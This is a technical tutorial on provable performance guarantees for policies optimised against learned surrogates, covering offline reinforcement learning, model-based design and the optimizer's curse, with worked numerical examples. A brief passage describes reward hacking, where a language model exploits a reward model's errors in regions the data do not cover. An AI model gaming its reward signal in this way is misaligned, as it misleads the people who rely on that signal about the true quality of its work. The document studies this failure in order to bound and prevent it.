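# Performance guarantees for a policy optimised against a learned surrogate when the data cover only part of the distribution

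## The problem, a worked example and the basic inequality

A common way to choose a course of action is to fit a function to records of past actions and their results, then search for the course of action with the highest predicted result. Researchers study this procedure under several names, including offline reinforcement learning, offline model-based optimisation and data-driven decision-making. "Offline" means that the analyst has only the existing records and cannot try out the new course of action before choosing it. A performance guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the result of the choice will meet or exceed a specified level. Such proofs are hard to obtain because the fitted function is reliable mainly for actions like those in the records, and a search for the highest prediction may select actions unlike them.

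A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The true objective, J(π), is the expected true value of what π does. Nobody observes J for a new policy, so the analyst uses a learned surrogate, Ĵ, which predicts a value Ĵ(π). The data distribution, μ, gives each action's share of the training records. Coverage is the extent to which those records contain the actions π takes. Its usual measure is the coverage coefficient, C(π), the average under π of the ratio π/μ, which is 1 when π equals μ and infinite when π takes an action the data never contain. The comparator is the benchmark for the chosen policy, often the best policy that the data cover well.

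In recommendation, the logs of an old recommender supply μ, a model of how users respond supplies Ĵ, and the old recommender is a natural comparator. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses this setting to motivate learning without live experiments on people. In protein and molecule design, a policy is a proposed design, J is the property that a laboratory would measure, and Ĵ is a regression fitted to designs already measured. According to *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), such a regression easily steers the search towards invalid designs with wrongly high predictions. In language model training, the policy is the model that writes answers, J is how good those answers really are, and Ĵ is a reward model, a second network fitted to human judgements of sample answers.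 The term "reward hacking" is familiar from this last case, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses it more generally for a search that exploits a surrogate's inaccuracies in regions without data.

### Three actions

Suppose there are three possible actions, A, B and C, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

| Action | Data share μ | True value J | Surrogate value Ĵ | Overestimate Ĵ − J |
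|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 |

The surrogate error, ε², is the mean squared difference between surrogate and true value under μ. Here it comes to

ε² = 0.70 × 0.01² + 0.29 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.70² ≈ 0.005,

so the root mean squared error, ε, is about 0.071. On a scale from 0 to 1 that looks like a respectable model. But C has the highest surrogate value, and an analyst who trusts the surrogate will choose it, expecting 0.90 and getting 0.20. B would have given 0.60, so the choice loses 0.40. It even loses to the old way of doing things: a policy that kept choosing at random in the proportions of the data would earn 0.526 on average.

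The error at C accounts for 98 per cent of ε², but ε² is still small because C has a weight of only one in a hundred in the average. Once the analyst chooses C, the same error has a weight of one.

This problem does not arise in ordinary prediction, such as classifying images by whether they contain a cat. Jiang and Xie point out that the practice of training and testing such models rests on the fact that a fixed classifier's error rate on n held-out examples lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.014. This is useful because the classifier will later be applied to images of the same kind. A policy, by contrast, changes which actions occur. A larger held-out sample from μ would confirm the figure of 0.071 more precisely, but C would still be a bad choice.

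### Why the highest score tends to be an overestimate

Choosing the action with the highest score generally favours actions whose scores are too high, so the large error on the chosen action in the example is not contrived. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, that is, right on average.

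The simplest case has three options, all with a true value of exactly zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, the average is 1.54. The expected disappointment, which is the average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

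The general proof takes two lines. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest surrogate value and π* the one that is truly best. Then

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*).

The first step holds because no policy has a higher true value than π*, and the second because none has a higher surrogate value than π̂. If the estimate at π* is unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the overestimate at π̂ is at least zero on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gets the same result from Jensen's inequality for decisions that optimise a sample average, and relates it to overfitting.

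The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share their errors, so that all are too high or too low together, because shared errors cancel when the options are compared. It also shrinks as the true values move further apart, because noise is then less likely to change which option has the highest estimate. The original paper's simulated figures for this second effect were wrong, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recomputes them and shows the same pattern.

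Uneven data make the problem worse. Suppose the surrogate for each action is the average of its recorded results, and that results have the same variance for all three actions. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. A has seventy times as many records as C, so the estimate for C is about eight times as noisy as the estimate for A, whatever the total sample size. A search for the highest estimate will tend to pick the action with the noisiest estimate, which is the one with the fewest records.

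So far the errors have come from noise, but the problem can also arise with unlimited, noiseless data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example. A treatment has a dose between 0 and 1, and the records cover all doses equally. The true result rises in a straight line to a peak just short of the full dose, then drops steeply to zero at the full dose. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which matches the data very well nearly everywhere. The fitted line is highest at the full dose, so the analyst chooses that dose, where the true result is zero. If the drop occupies the last hundredth of the range, the paper's formulas give a root mean squared error of about 6 per cent of the peak value, while the overestimate at the chosen dose is 99.5 per cent of the peak value.

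Bastani and colleagues also ran a much more realistic test. They simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, copying the make-up of a real programme, and built the simulation so that no feasible assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They then applied a published method that fits a model of employment, optimises the assignment against it and uses the same model to estimate the gain. The method estimated gains of around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent by similar means. Those figures could not settle whether the gains were real, though they may have been. In response to this criticism, Bansak and colleagues, who proposed one of the matching schemes, have since produced estimates that do not depend on a fitted model.

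The mistake is common. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported an improvement from a policy learned from data, Bastani and colleagues found 53 that measured the improvement with a fitted model. In 35 of these, the same model had selected the policy. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately.

### The certificate and the regret

Two pieces of algebra organise nearly everything that anyone can prove here. The first concerns the chosen policy alone. For any policy π̂,

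J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂) − [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

This is trivially true, and on its own useless, since the bracket contains the unknown J. But suppose someone can prove that the bracket is no larger than some number b(π̂). Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − b(π̂).

The right-hand side is a certificate, meaning a numerical lower bound on the chosen policy's true value. It equals the surrogate value minus an allowance for the surrogate's error at that policy.

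In the example, a correct allowance for C is at least 0.70, which gives a certificate of at most 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Subtracting the average error instead gives 0.90 − 0.071 = 0.829, which is not a valid lower bound because the true value is 0.20. An allowance can also be too large to be useful. If the allowance for C were 0.95, the certificate would be −0.05. This is a vacuous bound, meaning one that is true but no higher than the lowest possible value, which here is 0.

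The analyst also picks π̂ after looking at the surrogate, so an allowance that is valid for each policy separately may fail for the one selected. Smith and Winkler's unbiased estimates are the standard example of this problem. A proof must either cover every policy the search might return or use fresh data after the search ends.

The second piece of algebra compares the chosen policy with a comparator, π*. The comparator can be any policy, though the best one available is the most demanding choice. Regret is the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of it. Adding and subtracting the two surrogate values gives

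J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The opening bracket is the error at the comparator, counted as positive when the surrogate is too low there. The middle one is the difference in surrogate value. The last is the error at the chosen policy, counted as positive when the surrogate is too high. With B as comparator and C as the choice,

0.40 = (0.60 − 0.59) + (0.59 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.01 − 0.31 + 0.70.

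If π̂ has the highest surrogate value of all candidates, the middle bracket cannot be positive. Dropping it leaves an upper bound on the regret, the amount by which the chosen policy's true value falls short of the comparator's. This bound is the surrogate's underestimate of the comparator's value plus its overestimate of the chosen policy's value. Here it is 0.71, which is valid but well above the true regret of 0.40.

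Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a version that holds before anyone knows which policy will win. For any true objective and any surrogate whatever,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ inf over π of ([J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)]) + sup over π of (Ĵ(π) − J(π)),

where π* is now the truly best policy, "inf" is the smallest value that any policy gives and "sup" the largest. The authors also show that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller expression of this kind would always hold. On the three actions it is exact. The expression under "inf" is smallest at C, where it equals 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, the largest overestimate is 0.70, and the sum is 0.40.

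The most important feature of this bound is the asymmetry between its two terms. The "inf" term is small if there is at least one good policy that the surrogate does not badly underestimate. This is a modest condition, and a dataset full of expert behaviour may well meet it. The "sup" term is small only if the surrogate does not badly overestimate any policy, including all the bad ones that nobody ever tried. This is why, as Buckman and colleagues note, optimising a naive surrogate can go badly even with practically unlimited data from a near-optimal policy.

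Reversing the sign of the error at C shows the asymmetry in the example. Suppose the surrogate value of C is −0.50 instead of 0.90, so that it is too low by 0.70 rather than too high by 0.70. The root mean squared error is still 0.071, but B now has the highest surrogate value and the regret is zero. A measure of accuracy that ignores the sign of the error therefore cannot distinguish a harmless surrogate from a harmful one. This asymmetry is also the reason for pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its true value instead of the highest surrogate value.

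### Where the gap comes from

The error at the chosen policy is an average over the actions that the policy takes. Write J(a) and Ĵ(a) for the true and surrogate values of a single action a. Then

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) = Σ π̂(a) [Ĵ(a) − J(a)], while ε² = Σ μ(a) [Ĵ(a) − J(a)]².

Both sums contain the same bracket, but one weights it by π̂ and the other by μ. This difference in weights is the distribution discrepancy, and because of it, knowing ε does not directly give us the error that matters. The same holds at the comparator, with π* in place of π̂. The discrepancy can do little harm there if the comparator is B, which has 29 per cent of the records, but it can do much more if the comparator is C, whose coverage coefficient is 100.

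Inside the bracket there are two kinds of error. Let J̄(a) be the value that the same fitting procedure would arrive at with unlimited data of the same kind. Then

Ĵ(a) − J(a) = [Ĵ(a) − J̄(a)] + [J̄(a) − J(a)].

The first bracket is statistical error, which shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive, and the second is systematic error, which does not. The 0.90 for C may reflect two or three lucky results, in which case more records would bring it down. Or the records may measure the wrong thing, such as clicks when the true objective is satisfaction, and C may happen to be good at attracting clicks, in which case more records would leave the 0.90 unchanged. The error in the straight line fitted to the dose curve is also purely systematic, since its data were unlimited.

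Statistical error can also be systematic. Bastani and colleagues give a second construction, in which the form of the surrogate is correct and the error would disappear with enough data. Each person has a trait x, and their expected result is bx in every location, where b is positive. Almost everybody in the records went to the same location, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters everywhere or only there. The analyst uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, and it splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The two halves add up to bx in the usual location, so the predictions there are excellent, but only one half applies in the rare location, where the surrogate value is bx/2. For people with a negative x, bx/2 is higher than bx, so the optimised policy sends them to the rare location. The predicted gain averages about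 0.2b per person, but the true gain is zero.

A careful analyst would check the predicted gain with a second surrogate, fitted to a separate sample. That surrogate has nearly the same split and also predicts the gain. Agreement between independently fitted surrogates is good evidence that the error is not random, though it is only very weak evidence that the error is small.

### Two things called a lower bound

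A certificate is a lower bound on the performance of one policy. Theorists also use "lower bound" for a limit on what any method can achieve. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes a worst-case lower bound as the minimum amount of data below which every algorithm will fail on some problem of the given kind. Stated in terms of regret, it means that no method can guarantee regret below a certain level. Calling this second kind of bound an impossibility result avoids confusion.

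Suppose that the records contain A and B in unlimited numbers but never C. They show that B is worth 0.60, but they fit a world in which C is worth 0.20 as well as one in which it is worth 0.90. A method whose only input is the records has to choose the same way in both worlds. Choosing B gives a regret of 0.30 if C is good, and choosing C gives a regret of 0.40 if C is bad. The best hedge is to choose C with probability 3/7 and B otherwise, which has an expected regret of about 0.17 in each world. No method can therefore guarantee a lower expected regret against the best of the three actions, however many more records of A and B it has. If the comparator is B instead, choosing B has zero regret. This is why the comparator is so often the best policy that the data cover well, since a useful guarantee against the best policy overall may be impossible.

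Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved a far stronger impossibility result in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*. Their problem is to pick a limited number of items, where each item covers certain points and the value of a selection is the total weight of the points it covers. ("Cover" here is unrelated to data coverage.) No algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution the samples come from. This is true even though a simple algorithm with free access to the true values gets at least 63 per cent of the best value, and a learner with a reasonable number of samples can predict the value of nearly every selection to within a small factor.

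The proof hides one group of good items among many groups of bad ones. In small selections, good and bad items have the same value. Large selections almost always include "masking" items that cover everything by themselves, so the good items add nothing. With overwhelming probability, the recorded values are therefore the same whichever group is the good one, and an algorithm can only guess which it is. A modest guarantee is still possible, since Balkanski and colleagues remark that an algorithm can trivially match the best selection in the sample by returning it. The recorded value of that selection serves as a certificate.

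*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this theorem and two later ones of the same type. One of the later theorems concerns convex functions, which are among the easiest to minimise when an algorithm can query their values. A learner can predict certain convex functions with values between 0 and 1 well on average, but no algorithm can use polynomially many samples to guarantee a point whose value exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/2.

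Qian and colleagues then prove that, for several standard search methods, including greedy selection and projected gradient descent, the surrogate need only be accurate at the points the search visits. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy everywhere, but a low average error under μ does not establish it unless the search stays in the region covered by the data from μ.

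## Measuring how far the chosen policy strays from the data

A change of measure converts an average under one distribution into an average under another. A change-of-measure inequality bounds the surrogate's error under π using its error under μ and a factor, or an added term, that grows with the difference between the two distributions. This difference can be measured in several ways, and the choice can greatly change the guarantee for the same policy and surrogate.

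The error at action a is e(a) = Ĵ(a) − J(a). We assume for now that the analyst knows every average under μ exactly.

### Density ratios and the coverage coefficient

The simplest version multiplies and divides by μ, then replaces the ratio by its largest value, R(π):

Σ π(a) |e(a)| = Σ μ(a) [π(a)/μ(a)] |e(a)| ≤ R(π) × Σ μ(a) |e(a)|.

The allowance is therefore the largest density ratio times the mean absolute error under the data. For the three actions A, B and C, the mean absolute error is 0.0169. A policy that always chooses B has a ratio of 1/0.29 ≈ 3.45, so its allowance is 0.058 and its certificate is 0.59 − 0.058 = 0.532. For C, the ratio is 100 and the allowance is 1.69, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

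A second version uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

Σ π(a) e(a) = Σ μ(a) [π(a)/μ(a)] e(a) ≤ √(Σ μ(a) [π(a)/μ(a)]²) × √(Σ μ(a) e(a)²) = √(C(π) ε²).

The sum under the first root is the coverage coefficient, because μ × (π/μ)² = π × (π/μ). It also equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, because Σ (π − μ)²/μ = Σ π²/μ − 2 + 1 = C(π) − 1. The coefficient is 1.43 for A, 3.45 for B and 100 for C. Multiplying its square root by ε = 0.0707 gives allowances of 0.085, 0.131 and 0.707, so the certificates are 0.426, 0.459 and 0.193.

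The certificate for C is almost exact, since the true value is 0.20. The one for B is much too low, because the same ε is consistent with all of the surrogate's error being at B, in which case the surrogate would be wrong there by exactly 0.131. No bound that uses only C(π) and ε can do better, because the two sides of the bound are equal whenever the error is proportional to π/μ.

For a policy that always takes the same action, R(π) and C(π) are equal, but the density-ratio bound multiplies by this number and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound by its square root. With the errors in the example, the density-ratio bound gives the smaller allowance for any action with more than 5.7 per cent of the records, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives the smaller one for rarer actions. For a mixed policy, Jiang and Xie note that C(π), the second moment of the ratio, never exceeds the ratio's maximum, R(π), and it can be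 much smaller. For example, a policy that chooses B nine times in ten and C otherwise has an R(π) of 10 and a C(π) of 3.8.

Underestimates do not invalidate a certificate, so the analyst may leave them out of ε². If the surrogate value of C were −0.50 instead of 0.90, leaving them out would reduce the root mean square error from 0.071 to 0.008 and raise the certificate for B from 0.459 to 0.574.

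These results usually take the form of an error multiplied by a coverage factor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) bounds the gap between the simulated and real value of a policy trained in a learned simulator. The bound is the loss of a critic, a function trained to expose the simulator's errors, multiplied by a coverage constant. If the constant is large, the paper's remedy is to collect more data where the critic finds errors, which an analyst with a fixed dataset cannot do.

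### Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

Both bounds fail if π assigns any probability to an action that has zero probability under μ, because the ratio is then infinite. They also fail if π always picks one exact design from a continuous range, because a single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution.

Total variation copes with rare novelties. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that π and μ give to any set of actions, and it equals the sum of π − μ over the actions where π is larger. If no error exceeds M in size, then

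Σ π(a) |e(a)| − Σ μ(a) |e(a)| = Σ [π(a) − μ(a)] |e(a)| ≤ M × TV(π, μ).

A policy that follows the data 98 per cent of the time and otherwise does something entirely new has a total variation distance of 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, its allowance is the mean absolute error plus 0.02, even though C(π) is infinite. A policy that always chooses the same action has a distance of 1 − μ(a), which is 0.30 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.99 for C, so the bound is vacuous for B as well as C.

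The KL divergence is the average under π of the logarithm of π/μ. It grows much more slowly than C(π), because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so KL ≤ ln C(π). For any positive number t,

Σ π(a) e(a) ≤ [KL(π‖μ) + ln Σ μ(a) exp(t e(a))] / t.

To prove the inequality, we restrict the sum on the right to the actions that π takes, write μ as π × (μ/π), and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This gives ln Σ μ exp(te) ≥ Σ π [te − ln(π/μ)] = t Σ πe − KL. The analyst may then choose the t that gives the smallest bound.

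The KL bound requires the exponential moment of the error e, the average of exp(te) under the data, to be finite for some t. If the errors under the data are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives an allowance of σ√(2 KL). With a coverage coefficient of 10,000, this is at most 4.3σ, compared with 100σ from Cauchy-Schwarz. KL is therefore a much better measure when large errors are extremely rare and the policy has moved far from the data.

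It is hard to check that large errors are extremely rare, because they may not occur even once in the records. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right except on actions with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under μ, where it is too high by a million. Its root mean squared error is 0.001. A policy that takes those actions once in a thousand times, and otherwise follows the data, has a KL divergence of about 0.03, yet the surrogate overestimates its value by 1,000. If the errors have an unbounded tail of this kind, the exponential moment is infinite for every t and KL gives no bound. This matters in practice for language models, whose training often includes a KL penalty.

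Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the actions themselves are. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn μ into π. Suppose the error is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Pairing each action of π with the recorded action from which its probability came gives

Σ π(a) e(a) − Σ μ(a) e(a) ≤ L × W(π, μ).

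Suppose the records cover doses from 0 to 0.9 evenly and the policy prescribes 0.95. The density ratio is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, but the average distance from a recorded dose to 0.95 is only 0.5. If the error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of dose, the added term is 0.10.

Combining two measures gives a tighter bound here. The doses between 0.85 and 0.90 make up one eighteenth of the data, so by Cauchy-Schwarz the average error on them is at most √18 × ε. Their average distance from 0.95 is 0.075, which adds 0.015 to the bound. With ε = 0.01, the total is about 0.057, compared with 0.11 for the direct route.

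L is hard to determine because the error can be as steep as the surrogate and the true objective combined, and the analyst can examine only the surrogate. In the dose curve of Bastani and colleagues, the true result falls from its peak to zero over the last hundredth of the range, so L is about 100 times the peak value and the bound at the full dose is about 50 times the peak value. Dann and colleagues still often prefer Wasserstein distances to KL for comparing simulated with real transitions in continuous spaces, because Wasserstein distances take account of the geometry of the space and are less sensitive to estimation noise.

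Engineers sometimes limit the distance from the data without deriving a formal error bound. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) restricts its optimiser to wing shapes within a set distance of their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. The threshold is fixed in advance on calibration data and used alongside an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty. This makes large errors less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on the error without a Lipschitz constant L.

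The table gives the certificates for policies that always choose A, B or C. It omits the Wasserstein distance because the three actions have no natural distances between them.

| Measure | What it needs to know about the error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | – | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Largest density ratio | Mean absolute error | 0.486 | 0.532 | vacuous |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Root mean squared error | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.193 |
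| Total variation | Mean absolute error and a maximum of 1 | 0.193 | vacuous | vacuous |
| KL, errors known only to be at most 1 | Mean absolute error and a maximum of 1 | 0.071 | vacuous | vacuous |
| KL, all errors known | Full distribution of errors under μ | 0.383 | 0.297 | 0.200 |

All of these certificates are valid, so the analyst may use the highest one for each policy. The strong result for C in the last row requires knowing that one record in a hundred has an error of 0.70, and an analyst who knew that would have little need for the bound.

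The density-ratio and Cauchy-Schwarz bounds multiply the error by a factor, so if every error shrank to a tenth of its size, their allowances in the table would too. The total variation bound adds a distance, so its allowances would still be at least 0.30, 0.71 and 0.99 unless the analyst could also prove that the largest possible error had fallen. However, it stays finite even when the density ratio is infinite.

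### Coverage relative to the surrogate's form

The density ratio counts every difference between π and μ as a possible source of error, but many are harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a simulator that omits a television showing static in the background. Every policy has the same value in the simulator as in reality, yet the simulator fails any test that compares full sequences of simulated and real events. Similarly, the only differences between a policy and the data may be ones that a surrogate of the given form cannot get wrong.

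Let F be the class of functions from which the analyst picks the surrogate. Jiang and Xie replace the largest density ratio by the worst error ratio over the class. They define it for decisions over many steps, and for a single decision it becomes

max over f in F of Σ π(a) [f(a) − J(a)]² / Σ μ(a) [f(a) − J(a)]².

The mean squared error under π of any surrogate the fitting procedure returns is at most this ratio times ε². The ratio cannot exceed R(π), and it may be finite even when R(π) is infinite.

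Suppose half of the patients in the records took drug P alone, half took drug Q alone, and the new policy gives both together. The density ratio is infinite because no patient in the records took the combination. The surrogate estimates an effect for each drug and adds the two. Suppose that the true effects also add up, and let u and v be the errors in the two estimates. The surrogate's mean squared error on the records is then ε² = (u² + v²)/2, and its error for the combination is u + v. Since (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²) = 4ε², the error for the combination is at most 2ε, and the coverage factor is 4 instead of infinity.

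The general formula covers any linear surrogate. Describe each action by a list of features φ(a), and suppose that the error has the form w·φ(a) for some unknown weights w, as it does when surrogate and truth are both linear in the features. Let Σ_μ be the matrix of average products of features under the data, and m the average feature list under π. Then ε² = wᵀΣ_μw, the average error under π is w·m, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

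(w·m)² ≤ (mᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ m) × ε².

The bracketed factor is the feature coverage of π. It is large if the policy relies on a combination of features that hardly varies in the data. For the two drugs, Σ_μ has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and m = (1, 1), which gives 4 again. If each action has its own feature, as with A, B and C, the factor for a policy that always chooses a is 1/μ(a), which equals C(π). Feature coverage therefore improves on C(π) only when actions share features.

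This factor concerns only the average error. Suppose the data contain the values −0.1 and +0.1 of a single feature in equal numbers, the policy chooses −1 and +1 equally often, and the error is proportional to the feature. The average feature under π is zero, so the errors cancel and the surrogate's value for the policy is exact. But each prediction at −1 or +1 is wrong by 10ε. Jiang and Xie warn that coverage of the average feature is enough to estimate J(π), whereas accurate predictions for separate actions need the stricter ratio of mean squares, which is 100 here.

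The added terms can also be defined relative to a class of functions. One such version is the largest difference, over all f in the class, between the average of f under π and its average under μ. This is the total variation distance if the class consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if it consists of all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) builds such a maximum into a learning method, which searches F for the value function under which the new policy compares worst with the policy that produced the data. If F can approximate all bounded Lipschitz functions and the search ignores the recorded rewards, the method comes close to imitating the data. Using the rewards rules out some of the functions in F, which lets the policy depart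 from the data.

A bound based on feature coverage holds only if the assumed functional form is correct. If P and Q interact, the error for the combination can be far larger than 2ε, and this error would be undetectable from the records.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Researchers on domain adaptation study predictors that are trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known bound for this problem, which applies to binary classifiers, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They start from total variation, but object that it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it includes differences that could not cause errors for any classifier in the class.

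Their replacement looks at pairs of classifiers from a class H. For each pair, compare how often the two disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The discrepancy is the largest difference over all pairs. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that sum the joint error, λ. Then for every h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy + λ.

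The proof combines three inequalities. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the discrepancy. On the source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

Estimating the discrepancy requires no labels, so for a policy the analyst needs only the recorded actions and the new ones, not their values. The sampling error is still large, however. With m examples from each distribution, a class of VC dimension d (a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is) and a failure probability δ, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to their bound on the error rate. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples from each distribution, this term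 is 0.57, although the error rate itself cannot exceed 1. With a million examples from each, it falls to 0.07.

λ is a deeper problem, because measuring it takes labels from the target. It also pulls against the discrepancy. Let H contain every classifier on the three actions. Some member of H is then perfect everywhere, so λ is zero, but two members can agree on A and B and disagree on C, and the discrepancy for a policy that always chooses C is 0.99. That is the total variation distance again. A class with only constant answers has a discrepancy of zero, and then λ may be large. A useful bound needs a class small enough that agreement on the data forces agreement on the new actions, yet large enough to contain a function that is right about both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, the forerunner of the 2010 paper, had already called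 a good representation of the inputs a crucial factor.

### Optimised designs as the target domain

In ordinary domain adaptation the target is given. In design problems the search produces it, so the analyst can change the target as well as the predictor. Qi, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, took advantage of this. Their surrogate is a neural network in two parts. The first turns a design x into a representation φ(x), and the second predicts a value from φ(x). Their lower bound, given here as they state it informally, holds with high probability for a policy π:

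J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) + [J(μ) − Ĵ(μ)] − K × disc(φ under μ, φ under π) − (realisability error) − (statistical error).

J(μ) and Ĵ(μ) are the true and predicted averages over the data, so the first bracket is an error the analyst can estimate. The discrepancy compares the representations of the recorded designs with those of the new ones, and K is a constant that depends on the class of functions. The realisability error measures how far the best function of the representation is from the true objective, and it plays the same role as λ. Rearranged, the bound guarantees that the optimised designs are better on average than the recorded ones if the predicted gain exceeds the sum of the deductions.

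The training method, which Qi and colleagues call invariant objective models, is designed to make the discrepancy small. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the fit to the recorded values while penalising any difference between the representations of recorded designs and those of candidate designs. The second adjusts the candidates to increase the values the current surrogate predicts for them. A second network, the discriminator, measures the difference by learning to tell the two sets of representations apart. Of the several discrepancy measures Qi and colleagues tried, one based on the chi-squared divergence worked best.

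When a candidate is very unlike the data, the penalty makes its representation resemble a typical recorded one. Its predicted value therefore moves towards the dataset average, and the search does not favour it. Conservative methods, such as that of Trabucco and colleagues, instead push down the predictions for unfamiliar designs.

If the representation maps every design to the same point, the discrepancy is zero for every policy and the surrogate predicts the same value for every design. If the realisability error were also small, the bound would guarantee that every policy is about as good as the data. In the three-action example, it would guarantee that C is worth about 0.526, when it is worth 0.20. The realisability error must therefore be defined for the representation that training produced, and invariance can make that error large. Qi and colleagues assume that some suitable representation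 exists in the class, but training may not find it. A small discrepancy is evidence of safety only if the representation still carries the information that separates good designs from bad ones, and we cannot use the records to check this for designs unlike any in the data.

The method did well by the standards of 2022. Qi and colleagues tested it on four standard design tasks, which were a superconducting material, the body shapes of two simulated walking robots, and a controller with more than 5,000 parameters for a hopping robot. Its combined score was higher than every earlier method's in the comparison, and adding conservatism brought no further gain. Qi and colleagues caution that invariance will not always perform best. For the comparison, they set the strength of the penalty using the true objective, as earlier papers had done. A separate procedure that used only the records did about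 as well. It kept the training runs in which the discriminator could hardly tell the two sets apart, then chose the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer bound that also includes a discrepancy term, for surrogates that learn to rank designs. A design is near-optimal if its true value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The ranking error is the chance that the surrogate fails to place a near-optimal design above a worse one. It is at most the error on training pairs, plus terms for the size of the surrogate class and the sample, plus the largest gap that any surrogate in the class could have between its error on training pairs and its error on pairs of a near-optimal and a worse design. Lyu and colleagues identify this gap as the dominant source of error. The records do not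 determine the gap, because it depends on where the near-optimal designs are.

A surrogate with a low ranking error can also still lead the search to a poor action. Suppose B is the only near-optimal action and the worse actions are drawn in the proportions of the data. The surrogate correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks it below C. Because C accounts for only 1.4 per cent of the comparisons, the ranking error is just 0.014, yet the search still chooses C and loses 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report that their method, which shifts training towards pairs that resemble the important ones, outperforms twenty existing methods. They also conclude that when the near-optimal designs lie too far from the data, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

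### Estimating the density ratio

Some analysts know the ratio exactly, because a recommender can log the probability with which it showed each item, and a language model can compute the probability of any answer. With a dataset of past designs or medical decisions, the analyst usually doesn't know μ and has to estimate it.

A common method is to train a classifier on equal numbers of samples from π and μ. If p(a) is the probability that a came from π, the ideal classifier gives p = π/(π + μ), so the ratio π/μ is p/(1 − p). This formula is very sensitive to errors in p when p is near 1, which is where the largest ratios are. For C the correct p is 0.990. A classifier that gives 0.98 is off by only one percentage point, but the ratio falls from 100 to 49. The Cauchy-Schwarz certificate for C then rises from 0.193 to 0.405, twice the true value, and is no longer a valid lower bound.

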